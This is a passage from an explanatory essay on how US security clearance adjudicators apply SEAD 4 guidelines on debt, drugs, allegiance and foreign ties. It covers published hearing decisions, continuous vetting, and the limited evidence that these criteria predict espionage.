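Guideline F also treats affluence with no known legal source as a concern, because the money may come from crime, "including espionage". The adjudicator treats the wealth as possible evidence of a past betrayal rather than as a predictor of a future one, and the concern goes away if the applicant can show a legal source, such as an inheritance. The *Adjudicative Desk Reference* covers affluence, compulsive gambling and debt in separate chapters, although all three fell under one guideline at the time.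 SEAD 4 has since listed pathological gambling under psychological conditions and kept gambling debts under finances.

The difference between gambling and ordinary debt also affects how much weight a mitigating condition deserves. ODNI's review reported relapse rates of 19 to 34 percent after bankruptcy counselling, against 92 percent after treatment for compulsive gambling. An adjudicator who gave equal credit for completing either programme would ignore this difference.

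The reviewers found almost no direct evidence that the guideline predicts security violations, so they based much of this case on analogies with research on white-collar crime and misbehaviour at work. A lack of financial trouble removes a reason for doubt, but they warned that it does not show that a person is trustworthy, because workplace research suggests that good and bad conduct are not simply two ends of one scale.

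### Alcohol and drugs

Guideline G covers excessive drinking because it often leads to "questionable judgment or the failure to control impulses". This reasoning is entirely about reliability. An incident such as drink-driving can be disqualifying regardless of how often the person drinks. Turning up to work intoxicated, binge drinking to the point of impaired judgement, or ignoring treatment advice after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder can also be disqualifying.

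To mitigate the concern, the engineer has to show that the problem is old or unusual, or that she has changed. She might acknowledge the pattern, complete treatment, and then abstain or drink less, as her clinicians recommended. Telling her family and employer about her drinking would remove most of its value to a blackmailer, but none of Guideline G's mitigating conditions covers such disclosure. This omission strongly suggests that the guideline is not about leverage.

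Guideline H treats drug use as a concern because drugs may impair a person physically or psychologically, and because using them illegally raises doubts about her "ability or willingness to comply with laws". The second reason makes the guideline much stricter than the one on alcohol. Moderate drinking is not a concern, but "any substance misuse" may be disqualifying, as may a positive test for an illegal drug, any illegal use while holding a clearance, or a stated intention to continue misusing drugs.

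The mitigating conditions again require evidence of change. An applicant can show a pattern of abstinence by leaving the friends and places connected with their drug use, and by signing a statement that any future involvement is grounds for revocation. An applicant who misused prescription drugs after a severe or prolonged illness can also mitigate the concern if the misuse has ended. This resembles the leniency towards medical debt, since in both cases circumstances explain the conduct better than character does.

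However, the Bond Amendment, which Congress passed in 2008, prohibits agencies from granting or renewing eligibility for a current "unlawful user of a controlled substance" or an addict, and agencies cannot waive this prohibition. The amendment's other bars apply only to especially restricted information and allow waivers. They cover people who have served at least a year in prison for a crime, received a dishonourable discharge or been declared mentally incompetent. SEAD 4 defines "addict" and "controlled substance" but not "unlawful user", so it does not set how long someone must have stopped before they no longer count as a current user.

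### What rescheduling marijuana would change

Federal law sorts controlled substances into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule III is for drugs with an accepted medical use and a lower risk of dependence, such as ketamine and anabolic steroids. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana products from Schedule I to Schedule III if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved them or they are regulated under a state medical marijuana licence. The order did not legalise recreational use (National Law Review, *DOJ Orders Immediate Reclassification of Medical Marijuana Products*, 2026).

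A wider proposal to move all marijuana to Schedule III has stalled. According to National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026), the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) chief administrative law judge paused the proceedings on 29 September to consider a new GAO report on how agencies schedule drugs. Phillips, O'Malley and Pacicco (2026) were still writing about the pause in mid-November in *Tips For Employers Amid Marijuana Rescheduling Pause*.

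Even the wider proposal would change very little for recreational users, because Guideline H and the Bond Amendment apply to controlled substances in every schedule. Someone who takes ketamine at a party is already an unlawful user of a Schedule III drug, and a recreational marijuana user would be in the same position under the proposal. A clearance lawyer writing in ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana Reclassification and Security Clearances* (2026) therefore answered "no" to the question of whether the April order had made marijuana less risky for clearance holders.

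Medical patients are a harder case, because their use might now be lawful under federal law, and lawyers read the order differently:

- Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026), from a law firm, concluded that clearance holders and applicants still may not use medical marijuana, even where state law permits it, unless the guidelines change.
- Zelman (2026), in *DOJ Reschedules Certain Marijuana Products To Schedule III*, argued that lawfully obtained medical marijuana is no longer "illegal" for the purposes of disability law, so employers will probably have to accommodate patients as they would for other medicines.
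- The Department of Transportation took a stricter view for the workers it regulates. As National Law Review's *DOT Stance Firm* (2026) reports, the department said that nobody can prescribe marijuana from a state dispensary, because the FDA has not approved it, and so a state medical card does not excuse a positive test.

Neither disability law nor transport rules decide clearance cases, and ODNI does not appear to have published its own interpretation. Of the three readings, only Arnold & Porter's addresses clearances directly, and it is the safest for an applicant to follow. The Transportation Department's reasoning suggests that a patient with a valid prescription for an FDA-approved product has a much stronger claim to be a lawful user than one with a state card and a dispensary receipt.

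Even what counts as medical marijuana is in dispute. The DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries on 30 October (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Dickinson Wright's *DEA Guidance On Timely Applicants For Schedule III Medical Marijuana* (2026) describes the agency's proposal, three days earlier, to reject one in Minneapolis. Minnesota lets the same business sell to patients and recreational customers, and the DEA argued that such a licence does not meet its definition of a medical marijuana licence. If that view prevails, two patients with the same illness could be in different legal positions because their states license dispensaries differently.

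If the law came to treat a patient's use as plainly lawful, the Bond Amendment would no longer bar her, and her use would no longer be evidence about her willingness to obey federal law. The concern about impairment would remain, since the drug's effects do not depend on its schedule. A concern about workplace rules might remain too. A commentary that Federal News Network published in February 2026 noted that an agency or contractor may have its own policy against medical marijuana, and that breaking the policy would itself be a security concern.

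Under Guideline H, illegal drug use counts as evidence that a person may ignore other rules, such as those on classified documents. This evidence seems weak for many marijuana users, who probably don't think of themselves as lawbreakers because 40 states have legalised medical use and 24 have legalised recreational use. The evidence is stronger when someone keeps using marijuana after being told that a clearance requires her to stop, because she knows the rule and the consequences of breaking it.

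Congress could also change how agencies treat past marijuana use. In September 2026 Representatives Jamin Raskin and Zachary Nunn introduced the CURE Act. According to *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (Angell 2026), the bill would stop agencies from denying clearances over past marijuana use and help people who have already lost opportunities because of it. At present adjudicators must still consider past use, though they can treat it as mitigated if it was infrequent and long ago.

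### Allegiance, and conduct that needs no prediction

Guideline A differs from all of these because some of its conditions do not depend on a forecast. It states that a person who acts against the United States "has already demonstrated willingness to compromise national security". An adjudicator who learns that an applicant once sabotaged a naval base does not need to estimate how likely he is to do it again.

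The mitigating conditions fit this reading. An applicant can show that she did not know a group's unlawful aims and left when she learned of them, that her involvement was humanitarian and legal, or that it was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest. Each amounts to saying that she was never really disloyal. Repaying debts, completing treatment or telling her family would not help. Another condition covers involvement so old or unusual that it no longer casts doubt on her, so even Guideline A leaves some room for prediction. Its disqualifying conditions on association and sympathy also need prediction, since a friend who advocates violence is at most a sign of what she might do herself.

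*Foundations for Literature Review of the Adjudicative Guidelines*, a 2009 paper written for ODNI and listed in the Federation of American Scientists' online archive, distinguished conduct that justifies refusal by itself from facts that matter only for what they predict. Its example of the first was sabotage, and its example of the second was shared living quarters, since sharing a flat with someone harms nobody. The paper assessed the 2005 guidelines. SEAD 4 has since changed some of the conditions but still includes both examples.

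The 2010 financial paper applied the same distinction to the nine conditions then in Guideline F and classified all nine as depending at least partly on evidence about future behaviour. Only two could also rest on policy: deceptive or illegal practices such as embezzlement, and failing to file tax returns or filing fraudulent ones. An agency might reasonably refuse to trust an embezzler even if nobody had studied whether embezzlers leak secrets. Clearance officials had not made or endorsed these classifications.

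The grounds for challenging a criterion depend on whether it is a prediction or a verdict. If good research found that people in debt were no more likely than others to betray secrets, most of Guideline F would lose its justification. A similar finding about saboteurs would not oblige an agency to clear one. Officials defended the ban on gay employees as a prediction but applied it like a verdict.

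Some guidelines cover both conduct that is itself the harm and conduct that is treated as evidence of future risk. Under Guideline K, deliberately giving protected information to an unauthorised person is the harm that clearances exist to prevent. Careless storage of a document falls under the same guideline, but the adjudicator considers whether the person had proper training, reported the mistake promptly and responded well to correction, to judge whether it will happen again. The ban on current drug users combines the two differently, because Congress turned a concern about reliability into an automatic disqualification.

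| Guideline | Inference from the fact | What would remove or reduce the concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Allegiance | Verdict: acts against the country already show willingness to harm it | Evidence that she did not share or know the aims, or that her involvement was lawful |
| B. Foreign influence | Vulnerability: others could pressure or induce her through people or property abroad, or she may want to help them | A weaker lever, or ties to the United States strong enough to outweigh it |
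| D. Sexual behaviour | Vulnerability if others could exploit it; reliability if it is compulsive or indiscreet | Loss of its value as leverage; treatment, or time without recurrence |
| E. Personal conduct: lies | Reliability, close to verdict: she may deceive the agency again | A prompt correction before anyone confronts her |
| E. Personal conduct: damaging secrets | Vulnerability: somebody could threaten to expose her | Steps that make exposure harmless, such as disclosure |
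| F. Finances: debt | Reliability: weak self-control or disregard for obligations; also a motive to raise money | A cause beyond her control and a responsible response, or steady repayment |
| F. Finances: unexplained wealth | Possible trace of a crime already committed | Proof of a legal source |
| G. Alcohol | Reliability: poor judgement and weak impulse control | Time, treatment, and abstinence or reduced drinking |
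| H. Drugs | Reliability: impairment and disregard for law; the Bond Amendment bars current unlawful users outright | Sustained abstinence, treatment, or time without recurrence |

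## How does an adjudicator weigh the whole person?

Each guideline covers one kind of fact, but an applicant's file may contain several kinds. She may owe back taxes, have a brother abroad and have smoked marijuana two years ago. The adjudicator still has to reach a single decision about her. SEAD 4 lists what to consider but contains no formula for making that decision.

### From facts to a judgement

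The adjudicator starts by establishing the facts. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center's *Adjudicative Desk Reference* advises against relying on a source's opinion alone. If a neighbour calls the applicant irresponsible, the investigator should ask for an example, such as the time she moved out of a flat without notice. The handbook also recommends favouring sources who have been close to the applicant, because most people hide illegal or embarrassing conduct from everyone else. One credible source who knew her well may outweigh many acquaintances who noticed nothing.

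If a contractor's case reaches an administrative judge, the government must support any disputed fact with "substantial evidence". *ISCR Case No. 25-00814* (Foreman, 2026) describes this standard as more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance. (Foreman is an administrative judge, and ISCR is the hearings office's label for contractor cases.) The government can therefore prove an allegation without showing that it is more likely true than false.

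Next, the adjudicator matches the facts to disqualifying conditions. The guidelines presume a connection between the listed conduct and security risk, so nobody has to show that an applicant's debts, for example, would lead her to leak anything. The adjudicator also does not reconsider in each case the empirical question of whether debts predict leaks in general.

The adjudicator then considers mitigation. In contractor cases the applicant must prove any mitigating condition, and the government never has to disprove one. A judge may find that a condition applies fully, partly or not at all.

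After that come nine factors, which ODNI tells adjudicators to consider when they evaluate a person's conduct:

1. how serious and extensive the conduct was
2. the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
3. how often it happened and how recently
4. the person's age and maturity at the time
5. how far they took part voluntarily
6. whether they have reformed or otherwise changed permanently
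7. their motive
8. the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress
9. how likely the conduct is to continue or happen again

Most of these factors are much easier to apply to misconduct than to circumstances. An applicant whose mother lives in Moscow has done nothing that an adjudicator could assess for motive, recency or rehabilitation. In a case like hers, the adjudicator relies mostly on the eighth factor, the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress.

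In the last step, the adjudicator makes what SEAD 4 calls an "overall common sense judgment", evaluating each guideline in the context of the whole person. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process*, a one-page summary, describes the aim as an "affirmative determination" that the person is an acceptable risk.

### Why there are no thresholds

None of these steps involves a score. SEAD 4 sets no amount of debt above which an adjudicator must refuse a clearance, no number of years that must pass after drug use, and no weight for any of the nine factors. The *Adjudicative Desk Reference* explains that "the complexity of human behavior severely limits" attempts to set such thresholds.

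This is a good argument against a simple cut-off. A limit of $30,000 on debt would exclude many people who had been ill and admit a compulsive gambler who had only just started to lose. But the argument doesn't show that adjudicators make fewer mistakes than a more carefully designed formula would. To find out, somebody would have to compare the two on the same cases.

Because there are no thresholds, good qualities can also count. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center's handbook names three: a sense of social responsibility, self-control, and the ability to keep personal and work commitments over many years. A person with these qualities may be an acceptable risk even if she develops a drinking problem or falls into serious debt. However, the handbook is only a job aid, and agencies may not cite it as authority for refusing anyone a clearance.

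### Rules that limit the weighing

Under SEAD 4, a single concern can be enough for refusal, even if it is neither recent nor part of a pattern, so an otherwise excellent record does not guarantee a clearance. The directive also lets an agency stop investigating once it has reliable and significant disqualifying information. In that case nobody collects the remaining favourable evidence, so the adjudicator cannot weigh the whole person.

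Several small concerns can also add up. Guideline E covers adverse information from different areas that would not justify refusal under any other single guideline but, when taken together, suggests poor judgement or unreliability. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00403* (2026), the applicant had twice solicited prostitutes, had bought and used illegal drugs in 2022, and owed about $165,800. He had also faced four charges of assault and one of violating a restraining order. Three days before the hearing, the government alleged all of it again under Guideline E.

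The judge found for the applicant under the guidelines on sexual behaviour, finances and drugs. He found against the applicant under Guideline E and under Guideline J, where the government had listed the prostitution and drug allegations again as crimes. He therefore cleared the drug purchases under the drug guideline but counted them against the applicant under the other two. The Appeal Board upheld the denial. The criminal conduct was disqualifying anyway, so the combination rule was not the only ground for refusal, but the case shows that a fact cleared under one guideline can still count against an applicant under another.

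Lies are harder to outweigh than most other conduct, partly because much of the evidence for mitigation comes from the applicant's own account of, say, how she got into debt or how often she speaks to her relatives. An adjudicator who catches her in a deliberate lie has less reason to believe the rest of her account.

The Bond Amendment bans current unlawful drug users outright, so the adjudicator doesn't weigh the whole person in those cases. Its other bars restrict access to especially restricted information. When one of these applies, the adjudicator first weighs the case under the ordinary guidelines, and the agency may grant a waiver if the result would have been favourable without the bar. Adjudicators often can't predict whether an applicant will later need the restricted information, so ODNI requires them to check for these bars in every case.

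The adjudicator also has options between plain approval and refusal. If a concern is not serious enough for denial, the adjudicator may recommend approval with a warning that further incidents could lead to revocation. If it is serious enough but the agency can manage the risk, the adjudicator may recommend an exception, of which SEAD 4 defines four kinds:

- A waiver allows approval despite a substantial problem that would normally rule the person out, but only if the benefit clearly outweighs the security concern.
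- A condition allows approval when the person has partly mitigated the problem and the agency adds safeguards, such as extra monitoring, limits on access, regular financial statements or counselling.
- A deviation covers a significant gap in the investigation, for example six months or more of the past five years that nobody checked.
- "Out of scope" means that a reinvestigation is overdue.

Waivers and conditions change what the adjudicator is deciding. The test for a waiver includes how badly the government needs the applicant, which is not a factor in any of the 13 guidelines. With a condition, the agency can reduce the risk by changing the person's access or supervision, without first resolving every doubt about the person.

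### Debts and a family in Afghanistan

Foreman's case, decided in June 2026, involved both debt and foreign relatives. The applicant was a 60-year-old man from Afghanistan who moved to the United States in 2016 and became a citizen in 2022. A contractor had sponsored him since November 2024. He owed about $41,000 on five accounts, and his mother, sister and two brothers were Afghan citizens living in Afghanistan. He admitted all of this and asked for a decision on the written record, without a hearing.

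Foreman found two disqualifying conditions under Guideline F: inability to pay debts and a history of not meeting financial obligations. He then considered what had caused the debts. The applicant's finances had been stable until 2023, when his wife became seriously ill. Her treatment abroad cost more than the couple had expected, and the applicant lost his job at about the same time. In June 2023, well before applying for a clearance, he hired a debt-resolution company. By the time of the decision, he reported that the company had settled three debts and would soon settle the remaining three.

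The judge accepted that the cause was largely beyond the applicant's control, that such events were unlikely to recur, and that the applicant was making a good-faith effort to repay. The judge gave partial credit for financial counselling because the applicant had used a debt-resolution company but had not shown that he received any counselling. According to the decision's opening sentence, the applicant did not mitigate the financial concern, but this appears to be a mistake, because the analysis and the formal findings on all five debts are in his favour.

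Judge Foreman denied the clearance because of the applicant's family ties. He took official notice that the Taliban ruled Afghanistan and that terrorist groups there were known to target people with ties to American citizens. He then applied a presumption that people feel affection for, or obligation to, their immediate relatives. An applicant can rebut it, but this one had said only that the relationships were personal and non-political, that he checked on his relatives as needed, and that he was loyal to the United States. Foreman thought that even a distant relationship would leave some sense of obligation, and he found that none of the mitigating conditions applied.

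The adjudicator wrote that people may act "in unpredictable ways" when a choice could matter to somebody they love. He did not find the applicant disloyal. In a short, separate whole-person analysis, he incorporated what he had written under the two guidelines, noted that he could not judge the applicant's sincerity in person without a hearing, and concluded that the family ties remained a concern. In this decision, the nine factors added very little to the analysis of the guidelines.

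Suppose the applicant's mother and siblings had lived in Canada. Their contact with him, his feelings for them and his character would be the same. But Guideline B requires a "heightened risk", which means more than the normal risk of having family under a foreign government. The judge would probably have found no such risk, or would have accepted that the applicant was unlikely to have to choose between his relatives and the United States. With the debts already resolved in his favour and nothing else alleged, he would probably have received the clearance. Relatives in a friendly country still attract some scrutiny because, as ClearanceJobs points out, friendly countries also spy on each other.

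He would have been denied a clearance even if he had owed nothing. His repayments eased doubts about his reliability but could not make his relatives any safer from the Taliban.

### Could a judge have used the same facts to grant a clearance?

One could object that a method without weights can justify either result. A judge can list the favourable and unfavourable facts, then declare one list more persuasive.

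*ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (Harvey, 2026) is good evidence for the critic. The applicant was a 43-year-old engineer who had left Russia in 2016 because he disliked its politics and had not been back. He owned a home in the United States, was raising four children there and was active in his church. A manager, a friend and a fellow parishioner vouched for him, and he promised to report any threat. Harvey resolved in his favor the concerns about his six siblings in Russia, with whom he had little contact, and his wife's share of a flat there, worth about $52,000. But Harvey denied the clearance because of the couple's parents in Russia. The engineer spoke to his mother one to three times a month and had given her about $5,000 over the years, and his wife spoke to her parents about once a week.

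Harvey also wrote that the engineer's loyalty to his family, including his family in Russia, was a virtue that made him more reliable and trustworthy. A Russian intelligence officer could exploit that same loyalty. Harvey called the reasons for denial "more persuasive", but SEAD 4 does not specify how many years of good conduct offset having a mother in Russia. Another judge could have found on the same facts that the engineer's ties to the United States were deep and longstanding, and granted the clearance.

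Defenders can reply that judges must give reasons, that the hearings office publishes them, and that the losing side can appeal. In this case the reply is fairly strong, because earlier decisions left Harvey little discretion. In 2020 the Appeal Board reversed a decision to grant clearance to another applicant with relatives in Russia. It held that good character and community involvement do not give "a clear insight" into how a person would react to coercion. It also put a "very heavy burden" on applicants with family in hostile countries.

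Precedent also limited the smaller judgements. The engineer had reduced contact with his relatives after the government raised its concerns, but Harvey gave this little weight because the board treats behaviour from before the process starts as better evidence. His mother's obscurity did not help him either, because the board has consistently held that obscurity is not a meaningful measure of risk.

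The engineer appealed, and in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026) the board upheld the denial. Case by case, the board has largely settled how much weight to give an applicant's parents in Russia, which SEAD 4 leaves open. The outcome is therefore more predictable than the words "common sense" suggest, but an applicant would need to know the board's decisions to predict it.

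Appeals can also correct a judge who does not explain his decision. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00026* (2026), the board reversed the grant of a clearance to a man who had committed serious crimes as a teenager. The judge had listed mitigating conditions that he "considered" without saying which applied or why. He had also left out important details of the crimes and got facts wrong, for example by finding that the man's entire family knew of his crimes. The board concluded that the judge could not have found the conduct mitigated if he had weighed the whole record.

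The protection is limited, because the board will uphold a decision if the judge could reasonably have decided either way. A decision can be arbitrary if it is so implausible that a "mere difference of opinion" cannot explain it, but the board told the engineer from Russia that disagreeing with how the judge weighed the evidence was not enough to overturn the decision.

ClearanceJobs describes an applicant whose mother died shortly before the judge's decision. Her death may have removed some of the original concern, but the board rejected his argument, partly because it cannot consider new evidence.

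The constraint also seems to limit approvals more than denials. Judges must resolve doubt in favour of security, so a cautious denial is easier to defend on appeal than a generous grant. The two earlier foreign-influence reversals that Harvey cited both overturned grants, as did the board's reversal in the case about teenage crimes. Three cases are weak evidence, especially since Harvey cited two of them to support a denial. Judges still clear some people despite foreign-influence concerns, as Hogan (2026) did in *ISCR Case No. 23-02606* and Hale (2026) did in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*.

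Most importantly, the reply does not apply to many decisions. If an adjudicator approves a contractor employee at the first stage, there is no hearing, so no judge writes reasons that anyone could check. The contractor rules also do not cover Sensitive Compartmented Information or the government's own employees.

### Would two adjudicators agree?

The best way to measure consistency would be to give the same files to several adjudicators independently and count how often they agree. Published decisions are a poor substitute. In the case about teenage crimes, one judge granted a clearance and three board members reversed him, so they clearly disagreed over the same record. But the board had the judge's reasoning and was looking for errors, and government lawyers had chosen that decision to appeal, so this one case can't show how often adjudicators disagree.

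Hogan and Hale also granted clearances to people whom the Defense Department had first declined to clear. These grants are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because an applicant can add testimony and documents after the first decision, so the judge may have more evidence than the department had.

Harvey found for the engineer on six siblings in Russia because their contact was infrequent. Foreman counted a sister and two brothers in Afghanistan against his applicant, and wrote that infrequent contact is not necessarily enough to resolve the concern. The judges may weigh infrequent contact differently, or they may simply have been responding to different countries and evidence. The government had also put all the Afghan relatives into one allegation but listed the Russian relatives separately, which made it easier for Harvey to judge the siblings apart from the parents.

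Judges could also disagree about the debts. Foreman described the applicant's payments as consistent, at $491 a month from June 2023 and more from early 2025. But a ledger from July 2025 showed total deposits of only about $6,760, enough for roughly 14 payments in 25 months. The explanation may be innocent, such as an error in the starting date, but a stricter judge might have asked for it before giving full credit for the repayment plan.

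### From a single judgement to a standing one

RAND describes a six-step vetting process in which adjudication is the fifth step and enrolment in continuous vetting is the sixth. According to the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, most government employees who spied for a foreign country did not intend to be disloyal when they joined. An adjudicator can therefore be right to clear someone who becomes a risk years later.

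When new information about a clearance holder arrives, ODNI tells the adjudicator to consider whether the holder reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully, sought help where appropriate, changed her behaviour, and has resolved the problem or is likely to. The adjudicator must also consider whether to suspend the holder's clearance until the case is decided. Suppose police arrest an engineer for drink-driving on a Saturday. If she tells her security officer on Monday, the adjudicator has a lapse to weigh and some evidence of honesty. If she says nothing and an automated check finds the arrest a few weeks later, the adjudicator has the same lapse to weigh and a reason to doubt that she would report anything else.

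On 19 May, DCSA (2026) announced the end of contractor reinvestigations and the five-yearly questionnaire, but its *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2022) had already stated both rules. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA ended requests for reinvestigations in June 2026, so the old practice may have continued until then.

The main change in DCSA's new guidance is that the five years until the next questionnaire is due now run from the date of the last one. They used to run from the date of enrolment in continuous vetting or of the last investigation, whichever was later. For an engineer who completed her questionnaire in March 2022 and was enrolled in January 2023, the next one would previously have been due in January 2028. It is now due in March 2027. The aim is to keep self-reported information from getting too old.

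In 2022 DCSA noted that the move away from reinvestigations had led to far fewer interviews with clearance holders and their employers, and presented this as a saving of time. Automated checks can find a bankruptcy or an arrest within weeks rather than years, but they are much less likely to reveal that somebody has become bitter about her job, or that her brother has moved back to Russia. The questionnaire should reveal her brother's move, but only if she answers it honestly.

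Continuous vetting also produces many alerts, most of them minor. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review each one. The department rated 92 percent of them low-risk and 2 percent, or at least 10,000, high-risk. DCSA's system covers about 948,000 contractor employees, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. The agency has had trouble contacting some of the people whose records trigger alerts.

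A security executive at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. For them, an open alert works much like a temporary refusal of the new job, except that no adjudicator has weighed anything yet and they have no decision to appeal. The executive asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' own security officers in resolving alerts.

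DCSA hopes AI will speed up some of this work. An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the agency was trying to use AI to make "these little tiny decisions" and then bring the results to a human. Under SEAD 4, "appropriately trained adjudicative personnel" must still decide whether a person is eligible, but the small decisions could affect what they see. For example, if software had to decide whether a court record belonged to an applicant or to someone else with the same name, a mistake could add a crime to her file or leave one out.

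## Do the criteria identify the people who go on to betray secrets?

The guidelines presume that facts such as debt make a person a security risk. If that presumption is wrong, weighing the facts carefully won't help much. Testing it requires knowing how common the listed facts are among ordinary applicants and among spies, and there is much better information about the applicants.

### What investigators find

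The 2009 foundations paper written for ODNI counted the issues in a sample of background investigations open in 2008. The 4,247 applicants had 6,151 issues between them, one of which concerned allegiance. According to ODNI's review of the financial guideline, which used the same sample, 2,039 issues concerned foreign influence and 846 concerned finances.

The guideline that deals most directly with loyalty therefore gave adjudicators almost nothing to work with. ODNI later noted, in a synthesis of its research on the guidelines, that adjudicators can directly verify only one of the ten qualities for which President Clinton's 1995 order requires evidence, which is United States citizenship. They have to infer the other nine, including loyalty, honesty and discretion, from conduct.

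The issues investigators find also depend on their methods. The first sample included issues from electronic records but left out those that applicants admitted during a polygraph examination. A second sample, of 1,437 people, included polygraph admissions but left out electronic records, and crime and drugs both overtook finances. Presumably a credit file will show an unpaid loan, but few records will show that somebody smoked marijuana at a party.

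Many of these issues are minor. In a sample of 1,084 applicants, the foundations paper found that 398 (37 percent) had at least one important issue, meaning one graded significant, serious or extremely serious. The most common were financial. Important issues rarely occurred together. Of the 113 people with important financial issues, at most 12 also had an important issue under any other guideline, according to ODNI's reviewers. A typical hard case seems to involve one important issue in an otherwise decent record, unlike the applicant in the previous section who had debts, drug purchases and assault charges.

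### Three levels of evidence

To judge whether such issues predict betrayal, the reviewers sorted the available research by how directly it bears on the question:

- Level 1 evidence links the facts in an applicant's file to security violations themselves, for example by comparing the debts of spies with the debts of other people.
- Level 2 evidence links the same facts to similar misconduct, such as police corruption.
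- Level 3 evidence links an underlying trait to similar misconduct. If people with weak self-control steal more at work, and people in debt tend to have weak self-control, then debt might also be a warning sign for espionage.

For the financial guideline, they found three main sources at Level 1, two studies at Level 2 and considerably more at Level 3. Most of the evidence is therefore at Level 3, which requires the most assumptions.

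An indirect link can be much weaker than the links that make it up. A correlation is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. The review treats correlations between 0.24 and 0.36 as moderate, and those between 0.10 and 0.23 as weak. As a rough example, suppose that debt has a correlation of 0.3 with weak self-control, which has a correlation of 0.3 with theft at work. If self-control is the only thing connecting debt and theft, their correlation is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is just below the weak range, and that is for theft at work rather than espionage.

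One of the Level 2 studies came fairly close to a direct test. Oppler and colleagues examined what 2,519 employees of a federal agency had disclosed on their vetting questionnaires about bankruptcies, tax liens, court judgments and seriously overdue debts. They compared those answers with records of financial misconduct on the job, such as theft and misuse of credit cards. ODNI's reviewers concluded from the research as a whole that financial trouble tends to precede misconduct at work. But the outcome in this study was itself financial. We would expect people who had failed to pay their own bills to be more likely than others to misuse a government credit card, and that tells us little about whether they would sell documents.

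The obvious test is to record the issues in many applicants' files, clear some of those applicants, and see who later violates security. The foundations paper found no study that had done this as of 2009.

### Three studies of caught spies

The Level 1 research looks back at people whom the authorities had already caught. ODNI's financial review assessed three such studies, all with serious weaknesses.

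Katherine Herbig's 2008 report for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covered nearly every known case of espionage against the United States since 1947. Debt was a motive for 36 percent of the spies who began before 1980, 40 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and 30 percent of those who began later. About 12 percent had been financially irresponsible, and between 3 and 5 percent had declared bankruptcy.

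These figures are hard to interpret without the same figures for people who did not spy. If 12 percent of all clearance holders are irresponsible with money, then irresponsibility does not distinguish spies from the rest. Herbig had no comparison group because she was trying to describe spies rather than to predict who would become one. She also had to rely on information that emerged afterward, which an adjudicator might not have been able to find at the time.

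In his 1992 study of 100 caught spies, Stone tried to solve the second problem by using only information that could have been available when a person applied for a clearance. He tested whether the spies' motives were statistically related to ten characteristics of the kind adjudicators consider, and found that spying for money was moderately related to having financial problems. But he coded each spy's history himself, and nobody checked his coding. Like Herbig, he had no comparison group, and most of the characteristics were so rare that a few cases could have changed the results.

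Thompson's 2003 dissertation did have a comparison group. He matched 40 caught spies with 40 members of the intelligence community who were presumably not spies and were similar in gender, age, education, marital status and military status. He counted financial issues such as bankruptcies, repossessions, foreclosures and payments more than 90 days late. Nineteen of the spies had such issues, compared with four of the others. ODNI's reviewers considered this the most persuasive evidence available.

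The difference is unlikely to be a fluke, but with groups this small the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to about 13. Thompson also relied on what people reported about themselves. A convicted spy might emphasise money troubles to explain what he did, while a serving intelligence officer has a good reason to play down debts that could threaten his clearance. Both tendencies would exaggerate the gap. The study also can't show how many of the spies were already in trouble when an adjudicator cleared them.

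The financial review concluded that financial problems are a common risk factor, but that none of the three studies shows how accurately such problems predict a security violation. ODNI nevertheless judged the structure and content of the guidelines to be sound in its synthesis, which also drew on focus groups with academics and security professionals. ODNI probably meant that the guidelines are reasonable given what is known about human behaviour, because nobody had measured how often they give the right answer.

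### How much can a flag tell an adjudicator?

Even if the guidelines worked far better than this evidence suggests, and every spy had an important issue in his file, an adjudicator who found such an issue would learn little about whether that person would become a spy, because espionage is so rare.

In a group of 4 million clearance holders, slightly fewer than the number eligible in 2015, about 1.48 million would be flagged with an important issue if the rate were 37 percent, as in the sample of applicants. Nobody knows how many holders are spying. If the number were 50, a figure used here only for illustration, and all 50 were flagged, there would still be more than 29,000 flagged people for each spy.

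The flag does carry some information. One in 80,000 holders is a spy, against one in about 29,000 of those with a flag, so a flagged person is about 2.7 times as likely as the average holder to be a spy. But 2.7 is also the most that any flag this common could achieve. In general:

(chance that a flagged person is a spy) ÷ (chance that an average holder is a spy) = (share of spies flagged) ÷ (share of all holders flagged)

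If 37 percent of all clearance holders are flagged for important issues, the rate among spies can be at most 2.7 times as high (1 ÷ 0.37), because no more than 100 percent of spies can be flagged. If spies are flagged only as often as everybody else, the ratio is 1 and the flag doesn't help identify spies.

A rarer flag can do better. In Thompson's study, 47.5 percent of the spies had financial issues, against 10 percent of the comparison group. If those rates held for all 4 million people, a financial flag would pick out about 400,000 of them, including 24 of the 50 spies, and miss the other 26. That is one spy for nearly 17,000 people flagged, almost five times the average rate. Unusual combinations of problems might be more informative still. In the best case, where every spy fitted a pattern found in only 1 percent of holders, someone with the pattern would be 100 times as likely as average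 to be a spy, but there would still be 800 people with the pattern for each spy.

It may still be reasonable for an adjudicator to refuse someone over an unresolved debt, because an agency may decide that one major betrayal is worse than thousands of unnecessary refusals. But almost no one with a flag would betray secrets, so a flag does not make it probable that a particular applicant would.

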